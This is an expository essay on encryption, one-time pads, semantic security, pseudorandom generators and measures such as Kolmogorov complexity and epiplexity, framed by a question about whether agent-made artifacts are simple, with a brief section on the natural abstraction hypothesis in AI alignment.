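# Encryption, obfuscation and steganography: structure that agents make unreadable on purpose

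## Whether the things agents make are simple, and the ideas needed to ask it

Encryption, obfuscation and steganography are techniques for making information unreadable to outsiders. Encryption hides the content of a message, though an outsider can still see that the message exists. Obfuscation hides how a program works from anyone reading its code, while leaving the program able to run. Steganography hides the existence of a message by placing it inside something ordinary, such as a holiday photograph. The results can have a short description and still look like noise, or like nothing of interest, to anyone who does not know the secret, which makes them a useful test of what it means to call an object simple.

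Two hard drives of the same size hold the same archive of uncompressed photographs, but one copy is encrypted. An ordinary compression program can shorten the plain copy considerably, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours. The same program can't shorten the encrypted copy, whose bits look like coin tosses. But the owner has a short secret key that can turn the encrypted copy back into the plain one within minutes. Whether the encrypted copy is as simple as the plain one therefore seems to depend on whether the observer has the key.

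A larger version of this question concerns everything made by agents, meaning people, animals or machines that act towards goals. The known laws of physics fit on a page or so, and everything agents build obeys them, so these things may also have short descriptions in terms of those laws. Alternatively, agents may add structure that a physical description misses. An artifact's appearance does not settle the question, because artifacts with simple purposes need not look simple, as Wolfram argues in *A New Kind of Science*. An answer requires a measure of simplicity and some account of the observer who applies it.

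### Measures of simplicity

The unit of measurement is the bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) gives the example of a teletype alphabet with 32 symbols. Each symbol needs five bits, because five yes-or-no answers distinguish 2⁵ = 32 cases.

Five bits per symbol is wasteful if some symbols turn up much more often than others. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how much a sender can save by giving common messages short codes and rare messages long ones. Shannon entropy is the average number of bits needed to encode a draw from a known probability distribution:

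H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ 1/p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of outcome x. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so a long record of its tosses fits into roughly half the space. Shannon also proved that the best possible code comes within one bit of this figure: its average length lies between H and H + 1.

Entropy is a property of a source, not of any particular thing it emits. Suppose a courier tosses a coin to decide whether to deliver the plain drive or the encrypted one, and the recipient already knows what both contain. The delivery has an entropy of one bit, however many terabytes the drives hold. Likewise, ten tosses of a fair coin are equally likely to give 0101010101 and 1001011100, although only the first has an obvious pattern. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov accepted that Shannon's definition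 suits a stream of congratulatory telegrams but did not see how to apply it to the information in a novel.

The description length of an individual object is the number of bits in a complete description of it under some agreed code. A common version has two parts, a model and then the data given the model. For a photograph of a clear sky, the model might be the rule that each pixel nearly matches its neighbour, and the rest of the description would be a list of small corrections. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, write the total as L(H) − log P(x | H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the model H (here a model, not an entropy) and −log P(x | H) is the number needed to state the data x given the model. The best model minimises this sum. A model that memorises the whole photograph needs no corrections but takes a great many bits to state, while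 a model with no assumptions takes very few bits but does not shorten the description of the data.

This leaves open which models to allow. Ray Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin, working independently in the 1960s, allowed every computer program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts, however long the program runs. A string of 10,000 ones has low complexity because a program needs only an instruction to print a one repeatedly and the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits to store. The first million binary digits of π look patternless, but they also have low complexity because a short program can compute them.

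The choice of programming language has a limited effect on a string's complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain why in *Algorithmic Information Theory*. Given a compiler that translates one language into another, the shortest program in the first language, together with the compiler, is a valid program in the second. The string's complexities in the two languages therefore differ by at most the size of the compiler, which does not depend on the string. That difference is negligible for a full hard drive, but it is so large relative to a ten-bit string that the measure has little meaning.

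Most strings have no short program, as a counting argument shows. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. The number of programs shorter than n − k bits is at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹, which is less than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of the 2ⁿ strings, a fraction below 2⁻ᵏ, have a program that short. For example, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits. If someone fills a 10,000-byte file by tossing a coin 80,000 times, the chance that any program for it is more than one per cent shorter than the file is below 2⁻⁸⁰⁰. A string's complexity is never much greater than its length, because a program can contain the string verbatim and print it.

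The argument is about strings in bulk and does not show which ones are incompressible. No program can compute K(x) for every x. One can search for ever shorter programs, but in general there is no way to tell whether the best one so far is close to the minimum. Chaitin proved a stronger limit, that for any formal system of mathematics there is some length L such that the system contains no proof that any specific string has complexity above L. Finzi and colleagues note that L is often no more than a few thousand bits. In practice, people estimate K(x) with a compression program such as gzip, which gives only an upper bound. Gzip fails to shorten the digits of π, even though a short program can generate them. So although gzip also fails to shorten the encrypted drive, the drive could still have a much shorter description that gzip cannot find.

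A string can also have high K without having rich structure. A notebook entry also titled *Algorithmic Information Theory* rejects Kolmogorov complexity as a measure of complexity because it is highest for totally random strings. Finzi and colleagues give the example of randomly shuffling the pixels of an animal photograph, which makes the picture much harder to compress but leaves less in it to learn. When people say that agents add complexity to the world, they may mean that the results take many bits to describe, or that an observer can learn a lot from them.

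### Observers and keys

Kolmogorov's definition places no limit on running time. A program that takes longer than the age of the universe to print its output counts as a description, just as one that finishes in a second does. Real observers have limited time, which matters a great deal for the encrypted drive.

A key is a short secret string that lets whoever holds it read an otherwise unreadable object. The owner's secret in the example of the two drives is a key. A typical key might be 128 bits long, the length of 16 characters of text. An observer with unlimited time could try all 2¹²⁸ possible keys, stopping when photographs appear. An observer who tests a trillion keys per second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. Whether the drive is a photo archive or noise to an observer therefore depends on how much computation the observer can do.

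A bounded observer has a limited amount of computation. In theoretical work the limit is usually polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Trying every key exceeds this limit, because each additional bit of key doubles the work. Finzi and colleagues center their account of information on the idea that the same object can be random to one observer and structured to another, depending on how much computation each has. They replace Shannon's measure with a time-bounded entropy, which counts only what stays unpredictable to the best model that runs within the limit. The polynomial boundary is partly a convention. They point out that cryptographers have also studied narrower gaps, such as that between an honest user and an attacker who needs quadratic time, and they suspect that such gaps matter for machine learning.

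Having the key is a different advantage from having more computing power. The owner of the drive can use the key to read it on an old laptop, while an intelligence agency with the largest computers in the world may see only noise without the key. This difference depends on the unproven conjecture that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which cryptographers believe because of decades of failed attacks.

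### What a description in the terms of physics contains

These measures make the question about agents and physics more precise. They also show that short physical laws don't by themselves guarantee that everything in the world has a short description, even if the world follows from those laws.

The flaw is that a part can be more complex than the whole. *Algorithmic complexity*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, illustrates this with the Mandelbrot set, a fractal that shows new detail at every magnification although a very simple rule generates all of it. Describing one small piece of the fractal requires both the rule and the piece's location, and the location can take far more bits than the rule. Likewise, a program that prints every possible book in order is much shorter than one that prints only *Romeo and Juliet*. The entry applies the same reasoning to the Earth. If a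 multiverse unfolds deterministically from the laws of physics, a program for all of it needs little more than those laws, but a program for the Earth must also specify where in the multiverse the Earth is. One reader correctly objected that the shortest program for *Romeo and Juliet* need not locate the play in a library of all books, since describing the play directly may take fewer bits than giving its location. The play still isn't simple, because by the counting argument there are far too few short programs for most texts of that length to have one.

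A physical description of an artifact therefore includes the laws of physics and whatever else is needed to single out that artifact, such as starting conditions, a location or a record of chance events in its history. The question is how large this second part is for the things agents make, and whether it is larger or smaller than for a rock or a cloud.

Suppose a physicist records the magnetisation of every region on the encrypted drive. The record is complete enough to build a perfect copy of the drive, but it contains no explicit reference to photographs. An unbounded observer, with unlimited computing power, could work out from the record that the photographs are there. A bounded observer could not, even with every physical fact about the drive. Whether agents add structure that physics misses may therefore depend on whether "misses" means that the physical description lacks the facts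 or that no feasible computation can derive them from it.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Much of the current interest in this question comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want. In 2021 John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. A natural abstraction is a summary of some part of the world that many different learners would arrive at independently. A gear consists of a huge number of moving atoms, but only its angle of rotation matters for predicting the rest of the gearbox. In a box of gas, chaotic collisions wipe out every detail of the initial state except conserved quantities such as the total energy. Wentworth hypothesizes that for most physical systems, the information relevant far away is much less than the information needed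 to describe the system itself. The hypothesis also holds that these small summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and that a wide variety of minds would learn approximately the same ones.

Alignment researchers care whether AI systems form the same concepts as people because human values concern things like trees, cars and other people, not the positions of particles. If a system forms those concepts from its own experience of the world, researchers have some hope of finding them inside it and stating goals in terms of them. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth points out that a baby can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples, which would be impossible if every way of sorting images were equally plausible to the child. The natural abstraction hypothesis also covers things that agents make. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review of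 Wentworth's programme by Erik, Leon and Lawrence, says a car is probably as natural an abstraction as a tree.

It remains a disputed empirical claim. Erik and colleagues describe the evidence from neural networks as mixed, since separately trained networks often develop similar internal features but also some that do not match. *Abstractions are not Natural* objects that abstractions depend on the observer's senses as well as on the world, since a system without colour vision will never form the concept "blue".

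Encryption raises a difficulty unrelated to the senses. Wentworth himself observed in the interview that a system can behave optimally while encrypting everything that comes in and decrypting everything that goes out, with only noise in the middle. He expects training and evolution to produce such systems rarely, because both tend to favour strategies that survive small changes. But people build them deliberately. For example, two friends who exchange encrypted messages form such a system.

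## Encryption and the hiding of content

A cipher is meant to let two people exchange messages that nobody else can read, and it consists of three procedures. Key generation draws a key k at random from a large set. Encryption takes the key and a message, the plaintext m, and produces a ciphertext c = Enc(k, m). Decryption takes the key and the ciphertext and returns the message, so that Dec(k, Enc(k, m)) = m for every key and every message. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper knows all three procedures and sees the ciphertext but doesn't have the key, because a procedure that many people use is hard to keep secret and a key is easy to replace.

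A cipher should do more than prevent an eavesdropper from working out the whole message, since she might still learn half of it. She might also combine the ciphertext with what she already knows. Suppose she knows that the message is "yes" or "no", with equal probability, and that all keys are equally likely. If 300 keys turn "yes" into the ciphertext she sees and 100 turn "no" into it, the probability of "yes" rises from 50 to 75 per cent, though she still can't be certain.

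### Perfect secrecy

In 1949 Shannon published a definition that rules out any such shift. The work was older than that: according to *Shannon’s Theory of Secrecy Systems*, a memorandum of his on the mathematics of cryptography circulated among a few cleared researchers at Bell Labs in September 1945. A cipher has perfect secrecy if, for every message m and every ciphertext c that can occur,

Pr[M = m | C = c] = Pr[M = m],

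where M is the random message, C is the random ciphertext and the bar means "given that". Whatever the eavesdropper believed about the message before she saw the ciphertext, she should believe afterwards.

The Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, meets this standard for messages of one letter. In an example from *Perfect Secrecy*, the message is "a" with probability 0.7 and "z" with probability 0.3, and the eavesdropper sees "b". An "a" becomes "b" under a shift of one, and a "z" becomes "b" under a shift of two. All 26 shifts are equally likely, so the probability of "a" given "b" is (0.7/26) / (0.7/26 + 0.3/26), which is still 0.7. The cipher fails the standard for messages of two letters. The message "az" never encrypts to a doubled letter, so a ciphertext of "bb" rules it out.

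The one-time pad has perfect secrecy for messages of any length. Its key is a string of coin tosses as long as the message. To encrypt, the sender compares the two strings bit by bit and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, an operation written ⊕. With four bits:

message 1011 ⊕ key 0110 = ciphertext 1101.

Applying the key a second time restores the message. An eavesdropper who tries all 16 possible keys on 1101 gets each of the 16 possible messages exactly once. The key 1101 gives 0000, for example, and the key 0010 gives 1111. Since every key was equally likely, each message is as probable as it was before, and a faster computer would produce the same list sooner.

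A pad is safe for only one message. If the sender encrypts two messages with the same key, the eavesdropper can combine the ciphertexts with ⊕, which cancels the key and leaves the two messages combined with each other. This is often enough to recover both if they are ordinary English.

Shannon proved that the inconvenient length of the key is unavoidable. Take any ciphertext and decrypt it with every key. Each key gives one message, so if there are fewer keys than messages, some message never appears and the eavesdropper can cross it off. A second version of the proof uses entropy and so allows for some messages being likelier than others. Write H(M | C) for the average number of bits still needed to encode the message for someone who has seen the ciphertext. Then

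H(M | C) ≤ H(M, K | C) = H(K | C) + H(M | K, C) = H(K | C) ≤ H(K).

The first inequality holds because uncertainty about the message and key together is at least as great as uncertainty about the message alone. H(M | K, C) is zero because the key and ciphertext determine the message. The last step holds because seeing the ciphertext can't, on average, increase uncertainty about the key. Under perfect secrecy H(M | C) equals H(M), so H(M) ≤ H(K), which means that uncertainty about the key must be at least as great as uncertainty about the message.

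The owner of the photo archive would therefore need another drive full of random bits to get perfect secrecy. Compressing the photographs first would allow a shorter pad, since it would only have to be as long as the compressed archive.

### Where the message is

The same notation can be used to say where the photographs are once the owner has encrypted them. The mutual information between two quantities, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), is the number of bits by which learning Y reduces the average uncertainty about X. For the one-time pad,

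I(M; C) = 0,  I(M; K) = 0,  I(M; C, K) = H(M).

The ciphertext alone carries no information about the message, which is perfect secrecy restated. The key alone carries none either, because the sender tossed the coins without looking at the message. The two together carry all of it. A message of one bit, itself a fair coin toss, shows how this is possible. Four cases are equally likely:

| Message | Key | Ciphertext |
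|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who sees only a ciphertext of 1 can't tell whether the message is 0, as in the second row, or 1, as in the third. A key of 1 doesn't reveal the message by itself either, because it appears in the second row, where the message is 0, and the fourth, where it is 1. Each pair of key and ciphertext appears in only one row, so someone who has both can determine the message.

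The key and the ciphertext have symmetrical roles. If a stranger found two drives, one holding the pad and the other the encrypted archive, no test could show which was which, and combining them in either order would recover the photographs. The photographs are encoded only in the relation between the drives, which may be on different continents. A complete physical description of one drive therefore contains no information about the photographs, and even unlimited computing power could not recover them from it.

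With a short key the position is almost reversed. The chain of inequalities above gives H(M | C) ≤ H(K) for every cipher, so

I(M; C) ≥ H(M) − H(K).

If the archive of photographs holds a terabyte of information and the key is 128 bits long, the ciphertext alone carries all but at most 128 bits of that information. An eavesdropper with the encrypted drive has nearly all the information but no feasible way to extract it.

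### How the plaintext's regularity betrays a weak cipher

When the key is short, an eavesdropper is unsure of the message at first but becomes more certain as she intercepts more ciphertext. Shannon worked this out for a Caesar cipher applied to a passage that began "creas", from the middle of the word "increases". After one letter, each of the 26 possible readings was as likely as that letter is in English. After three letters, four plausible readings remained. After four, there were two, and the wrong one, "pern", was more likely, with a probability of 63 per cent. The fifth letter was enough to identify the correct reading.

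The unicity distance is the number of letters at which only one reasonable solution remains. An estimate for a simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with the same substitute throughout, starts with the number of keys. There are 26! of them (26 × 25 × 24 and so on), or about 4 × 10²⁶, which is about 88 bits of key. A letter picked at random, with every letter equally likely, carries log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits, but English text carries only about 1.5 bits a letter because much of it is predictable from what came before. The difference, about 3.2 bits a letter, is the redundancy of English.

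Decrypting with a wrong key gives something close to a random string of letters. The chance that N random letters happen to read as English is about 2^(−3.2N). With 2⁸⁸ keys to try, the expected number of wrong keys that give readable English is

2⁸⁸ × 2^(−3.2N) = 2^(88 − 3.2N).

This falls to one when N = 88/3.2, or about 28 letters, and to about 2⁻⁴⁰, less than one in a trillion, by 40 letters. The estimate is rough because wrong decryptions are not quite random. A doubled letter, for example, stays doubled under every key. But the estimate is close to Shannon's own figure of about 27 letters, and it fits his report that a cryptogram of 30 letters nearly always had a single solution, while it was usually easy to find several for one of 20 letters.

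A unique solution may still be hard to find. According to lecture slides from the University of Virginia (2001), a codebreaker with less ciphertext than the unicity distance can't tell whether a guess is right, but the distance isn't the amount needed to break the cipher in practice. A machine that tested a million substitution keys a second would need about six trillion years, on average, to reach the right one. People solve newspaper cryptograms in an evening because they don't test whole keys. They guess that the most common symbol stands for "e", check whether the guess makes sense elsewhere, and go on to the next letter. Shannon calculated that counting the letters in a 200-letter cryptogram is enough on its own to cut the number of plausible keys from about 10²⁶ to about 10¹⁴.

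Each of these steps depends on regularities in the plaintext. If the sender had enciphered letters drawn at random, the plaintext would have no redundancy and every key would give an equally plausible message. The unicity distance would then be infinite, and even a substitution cipher would be unbreakable.

Photographs are at least as regular as English. If the archive compresses to half its size, each stored bit has about half a bit of redundancy, and a 128-bit key has a unicity distance of roughly 256 bits. In principle, 32 bytes of the encrypted drive are enough to determine the key, so the owner is relying entirely on how hard it is to search for it.

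### Short keys and semantic security

Many modern ciphers combine the message with a pad, as the one-time pad does, but generate the pad from a short random key. They use a pseudorandom generator, an efficient procedure that stretches the key, or seed, into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. Designers also prevent a solver from finding the key by gradually improving a guess, as people do with newspaper cryptograms. Changing a single bit of the key changes about half the bits of the output, so an almost correct key produces text as unreadable as a completely wrong one does.

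A cipher whose key is shorter than the message cannot have perfect secrecy. Cryptographers needed a weaker definition that still ruled out partial leaks. *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1982) proposed a scheme meant to give no information about the plaintext to an adversary who has the ciphertext and knows the encryption algorithm. The scheme uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a published key but only the owner of the matching private key can decrypt. Earlier public-key schemes aimed to make the message hard to recover, which is a lower standard.

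Mental poker, which people play at a distance without physical cards, shows why it isn't enough for encryption to be hard to break. One protocol represented cards by numbers and dealt them in encrypted form. Goldwasser and Micali's *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984) cites Richard Lipton's discovery that a player could easily compute one bit of information about a hidden card without breaking the encryption. The encryption preserved whether a card's number was a perfect square in the scheme's modular arithmetic, so anyone could sort the hidden cards into squares and non-squares.

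Goldwasser and Micali's definition is semantic security. A cipher is semantically secure if whatever a bounded observer can compute about the plaintext from the ciphertext, it could compute almost as well without the ciphertext. An equivalent definition takes the form of a game between an attacker and a sender:

1. The attacker chooses two messages of the same length.
2. The sender generates a key, tosses a fair coin to pick one of the two messages, and encrypts it.
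3. The attacker examines the ciphertext and guesses which message it contains.

An attacker who guesses blindly wins half the time. The cipher is secure if no attacker limited to polynomial time beats that rate by more than a negligible amount, meaning an amount that eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other such fraction as the key length n grows. This game covers every kind of leak. For example, if an attacker could tell from an encrypted photograph whether it showed a face, she could submit one picture with a face and one without, and win.

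Every attacker wins exactly half the time against the one-time pad. An unbounded attacker can almost always beat a cipher with a short key by trying every key. Even a bounded attacker can guess one key at random and check whether it works, which raises her chance of winning above one half by about 2⁻¹²⁹ if the key has 128 bits. This is why the definition requires only that the attacker's advantage be negligible.

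The attacker in this game is harder to defend against if she can also obtain encryptions of texts she chooses. *Formal Models for Cryptography* considers a user who sends "Yes" or "No" with a deterministic cipher, one that always turns the same plaintext into the same ciphertext. The attacker gets "Yes" encrypted and compares the result with the message she intercepted to learn which word was sent. In public-key encryption she can encrypt "Yes" herself, since the encryption key is public.

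Goldwasser and Micali saw that the remedy is to make encryption random. They encrypt one bit at a time, using a yes-or-no property of numbers that only the holder of the private key can test. The sender picks a random number with the property to send a 1, and a random number without it to send a 0. Two encryptions of "Yes" then have nothing visible in common. This makes the ciphertext longer, because each plaintext must have many possible ciphertexts.

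Semantic security does not require a ciphertext to look random. A sender could add a thousand zeros to the end of every ciphertext without helping an attacker guess which message it contained. When ciphertexts also look like random bits, as the contents of the encrypted drive do, the encryption scheme meets an additional condition that cryptographers call pseudorandom ciphertexts.

### Encryption and compression

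A well-compressed file looks random too, because a good compressor leaves few patterns that could be used to compress it further. Gzip will fail to shrink a compressed photo archive much as it fails to shrink an encrypted one. But anyone with the right program can decompress the compressed archive without knowing any secret.

*On Pseudorandom Encodings* (Agrikola, Couteau et al., 2020) distinguishes pseudorandom encodings from encryption with pseudorandom ciphertexts. A pseudorandom encoding of a data source consists of an efficient encoder E and an efficient decoder D. For a sample y from the source, D(E(y)) = y with overwhelming probability, and E(y) is indistinguishable from a uniformly random string. The encoding has no key, so anyone can decode the string, and it has to look random even to people who do. Pseudorandom ciphertexts have to look random only to people without the key.

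An encoded photograph can look random even to someone who has the decoder, but only if a string of coin tosses would also decode to a plausible photograph. Otherwise, an observer could tell the two strings apart by decoding them. The randomness of the encoded string therefore comes from the source of the photographs, and it disappears if the observer already knows which photograph to expect. With encryption, the randomness comes from the key, so the ciphertext looks random even to an attacker who chose the plaintext.

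Such encodings can protect messages encrypted with weak passwords. Agrikola and colleagues give the example of a random five-letter English word encrypted with an easily guessed secret. Suppose the dictionary has 8,192 such words, the computer stores each as 40 bits, and the secret is a four-digit PIN. An attacker can try all 10,000 PINs. A wrong PIN gives 40 more or less random bits, which spell a word in the dictionary about once in 134 million attempts, so the only word that appears is almost certainly the right one. If the sender instead numbers the words and encrypts the chosen word's 13-bit number, every PIN gives some word, and the attacker can't tell which is correct. This is another example of the unicity distance, because the encoding has removed the redundancy that let her check her guesses.

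Compressing a source perfectly would give a pseudorandom encoding of it, but efficient programs can't compress every source perfectly if pseudorandom generators exist. Consider a generator that stretches 128-bit seeds into strings of a million bits. An efficient program that compressed its output perfectly would shrink each string to about 128 bits. Almost no string of a million real coin tosses can be shrunk that far, so the program could tell the two kinds of string apart. By definition, no efficient program can distinguish a pseudorandom generator's output from coin tosses. So if ciphers with short keys are secure, some data have very short descriptions that no efficient compressor can find.

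Pseudorandom encodings avoid this conflict because they need not be shorter than the original. The generator's output already looks random, so it can serve as its own encoding. Agrikola and colleagues find that, under one set of unproven cryptographic assumptions, some sources that a program can efficiently sample have no pseudorandom encoding. Under another set, which includes a strong form of program obfuscation, every such source has one if a trusted party publishes a suitable string for everyone to use.

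### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption hides the content of a message but little else, and it can leave the message's length visible. The semantic security game therefore requires the attacker's two messages to have the same length. Otherwise she could submit a single word and a novel, and tell the ciphertexts apart by size. When there are only a few possible messages, length can reveal the content. If a clinic sends each patient one of three standard letters of different lengths, the size of the encrypted file shows which letter it was. The clinic can pad every letter to the length of the longest, but someone who sends both short notes and films would have to make every note as large as a film.

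An eavesdropper on a network also sees when each message travels and between which addresses, because the network needs the addresses to deliver it. A sudden rise in encrypted traffic between two companies may suggest a merger, even if none of the messages can be read. Stored data can be revealing too. Many encryption programs begin a file or disk with an unencrypted header that identifies the program and the cipher, so that the owner's software can open it. This header is as structured as any other file header, even if everything after it looks like noise.

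Finally, an eavesdropper can usually see that someone has encrypted something. Shannon anticipated the objection that secrecy isn't perfect if the enemy learns that a message was sent. He proposed including a blank among the possible messages, and encrypting and sending it whenever there was nothing to say. This conceals which transmissions matter, but not that the two parties have an encrypted channel. It also doesn't help the owner of an encrypted drive. A drive full of apparently random bits is unusual, and a customs officer who can't read it can still ask for the key. To avoid being asked, the owner has to hide the existence of the encrypted data, which requires steganography.

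## In what sense ciphertext is incompressible

Most ciphertext has a short description, even though it looks like coin tosses. The owner of the encrypted drive could write down the key, the cipher's code and a compressed copy of the photographs, and a computer could rebuild the drive from these bit for bit. If the plain archive compresses to half its size, the description is about half as long as the drive. An outsider has no efficient way to find this description.

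The gap is widest when the plaintext is trivial. Suppose someone encrypts a one-megabyte file (8,000,000 bits) of zeros with a 256-bit key. Gzip won't shorten the result, but a complete description of it fits on a page or two. Depending on the measure, the encrypted file contains anywhere from 256 to 8,000,000 bits of information.

### One-way functions and pseudorandom generators

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert on a typical input. Multiplication of large primes is the usual example. A computer multiplies two 300-digit primes in well under a second, but nobody has published a method by which an ordinary computer could recover the primes from their product in a reasonable time. Formally, a function f that a program can compute in polynomial time is one-way if, for every efficient algorithm A,

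Pr[A(f(x)) is an input that f maps to f(x)] is negligible,

where x is a random string of n bits. The algorithm may toss coins, and it succeeds if it finds any input that gives the right output, even if it isn't the original x. The definition requires failure on nearly all inputs because people pick keys at random. A function that was hard to invert only on a few rare inputs would protect almost nobody.

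A pseudorandom generator G, which stretches a random seed s of k bits into n bits, must satisfy a similarly exact condition. For every efficient test D,

| Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1] | ≤ ε(k),

where u is a string of n fair coin tosses and ε(k), the test's advantage, is negligible. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that this is equivalent to a condition on prediction: no efficient algorithm that has seen the beginning of the output can guess the next bit noticeably more than half the time.

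The definition covers every efficient use of randomness. Finzi and colleagues give the example of quicksort, a sorting program that can make random choices as it runs. If quicksort ran noticeably slower with a generator's output than with real coin tosses, its running time could be used to tell the two apart. It must therefore run nearly as fast with a secure generator. John von Neumann joked that anyone who produces random digits by arithmetic is "in a state of sin". He was right by Kolmogorov's measure, since a long string that a short program produces is never random. Cryptographers require only that the string pass every test that can be run in a feasible amount of time.

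One-way functions exist if and only if pseudorandom generators do. A generator is hard to invert, since anyone who could recover seeds could tell its output from coin tosses, almost no string of which has a seed. The converse, that any one-way function yields a generator, is much harder to prove, and Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby published a proof in 1999. The simplest case is a one-way function f that rearranges the n-bit strings, so that no two inputs share an output. The generator takes a random input s and a random mask h, each n bits long, and outputs f(s), h and one further bit that records whether the mask picks out an odd or even number of 1s in s. The first 2n bits are perfectly random. They also determine the last bit, but Goldreich and Levin proved that anyone who could guess it from them noticeably better than chance could invert f. The generator therefore turns 2n random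 bits into 2n + 1 bits that look random, and repeating the procedure stretches them further.

Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, note that encryption with a shared secret key, digital signatures and commitment schemes (the digital equivalent of sealed envelopes) are also possible if and only if one-way functions exist. Public-key encryption needs stronger assumptions.

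### One file measured several ways

Suppose the owner of the file of zeros encrypts it in counter mode. A block cipher such as AES encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with the key, turning each number into a block of 128 bits. Joined together, the blocks form a pad, which the program combines with the message using ⊕. A megabyte needs 62,500 blocks. Combining a bit with 0 leaves it unchanged, so the ciphertext of a file of zeros is the pad itself, which is the output of a generator whose seed is the key. Programmers also use this construction to generate random numbers when they don't need secrecy. Finzi and colleagues mention that JAX, a machine learning library, generates its random numbers this way, using a cipher called Threefish.

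The file is 8,000,000 bits long. Its Shannon entropy depends on how the owner chose the key. There are 2²⁵⁶ keys and so at most 2²⁵⁶ possible files, which means the entropy is at most 256 bits. If all keys were equally likely, it is almost exactly 256 bits, because two keys are extremely unlikely to give the same megabyte.

A program that prints the file needs only the key, the cipher and a loop that counts to 62,500. A compact version of AES takes perhaps a kilobyte of code, so the Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 256 + 8,000 bits, roughly a thousandth of the file's length. It also can't be much below the 256 bits of the key. A random key almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, and with unlimited time, any program that prints the file could be made to print the key by adding a search through every possible key.

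Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, written Kᵗ, is the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a time limit t. The program that contains the key finishes in a fraction of a second, so Kᵗ is still at most about 8,256 bits.

Time-bounded entropy gives a very different answer. Finzi and colleagues define it together with epiplexity for a random source X, such as the encrypted file when the key is random. A model P is a program that assigns a probability to every possible file and can also draw samples, all within a time limit T. The best model P* is the one that minimises

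|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the model's length in bits and E is the average over the source. The time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the second term for the best model, the average number of bits needed to encode a file with the model's help. The epiplexity S_T(X) is |P*|, the length of the best model. For the encrypted zeros, no efficient model does appreciably better than treating all files as equally likely. The time-bounded entropy is therefore about 8,000,000 bits, and the epiplexity is the length of a trivial program that assigns every file the same probability.

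Håstad and his co-authors anticipated the idea in 1999. According to *Entropic measures of quantum information* (2026), they defined a pseudo-entropy that measures how much randomness a source appears to have to an efficient observer.

The table compares the file with four others of the same length. In each entry, c is the length of a different short program. The figures for English are rough and assume a million characters, each stored in eight bits and carrying about 1.5 bits of information.

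| 8,000,000 bits of | Shannon entropy | Kolmogorov complexity | Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros encrypted with a 256-bit key | 256 | 256 + c at most | 256 + c at most | about 8,000,000 | c |
| Fair coin tosses | 8,000,000 | about 8,000,000 | about 8,000,000 | about 8,000,000 | c |
| One-time-pad ciphertext | 8,000,000 | about 8,000,000 | about 8,000,000 | about 8,000,000 | c |
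| Binary digits of π | 0 | c | c | about 0 | c |
| English text | about 1.5 million | about 1.5 million | 1.5 million or more | 1.5 million or more | high, and grows with the amount of text |

Perfect secrecy makes the ciphertext of a one-time pad exactly uniform, whatever the message, so the one-time pad has the same entries as coin tosses. Almost every such ciphertext is incompressible, even to an observer with unlimited time. Ciphertext made with a short key differs from one-time pad ciphertext in the first three measures and matches it in the last two.

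The digits of π have a time-bounded entropy close to zero, though they may look like noise to someone who doesn't recognise them. The definition refers to the best efficient model, whether or not anyone has thought of it, and that model contains a program for π. The best model of the encrypted zeros can likewise contain the code of the cipher. It can't usefully contain the key, because a model with one particular key would fit only one of the 2²⁵⁶ possible files. For an observer who receives the key as an extra input, the time-bounded entropy is zero, and the best model is about a kilobyte of cipher code.

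Unlike the others, English contains a lot that a model can learn. Finzi and colleagues estimated epiplexity by training neural networks of up to 160 million parameters on web text, records of chess games and small images. The web text had the most epiplexity and the images the least, although the images contained the most information in total. More than 99 per cent of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as the exact values of pixels. Even in the text, epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information.

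### The theorem behind the last two columns

The entries for the encrypted zeros follow from a theorem that Finzi and colleagues published in January 2026. Let G be a pseudorandom generator that stretches k bits to n, and let ε(k) bound the advantage of every efficient test. Then

n − 2 − nε(k) < H_Poly(G(U_k)) ≤ n + c,

S_Poly(G(U_k)) ≤ c + nε(k),

where U_k is a random seed of k bits, "Poly" means that the time limit is polynomial, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or k. The generator's output contains almost the maximum amount of apparent randomness and almost no structure that an efficient observer could learn.

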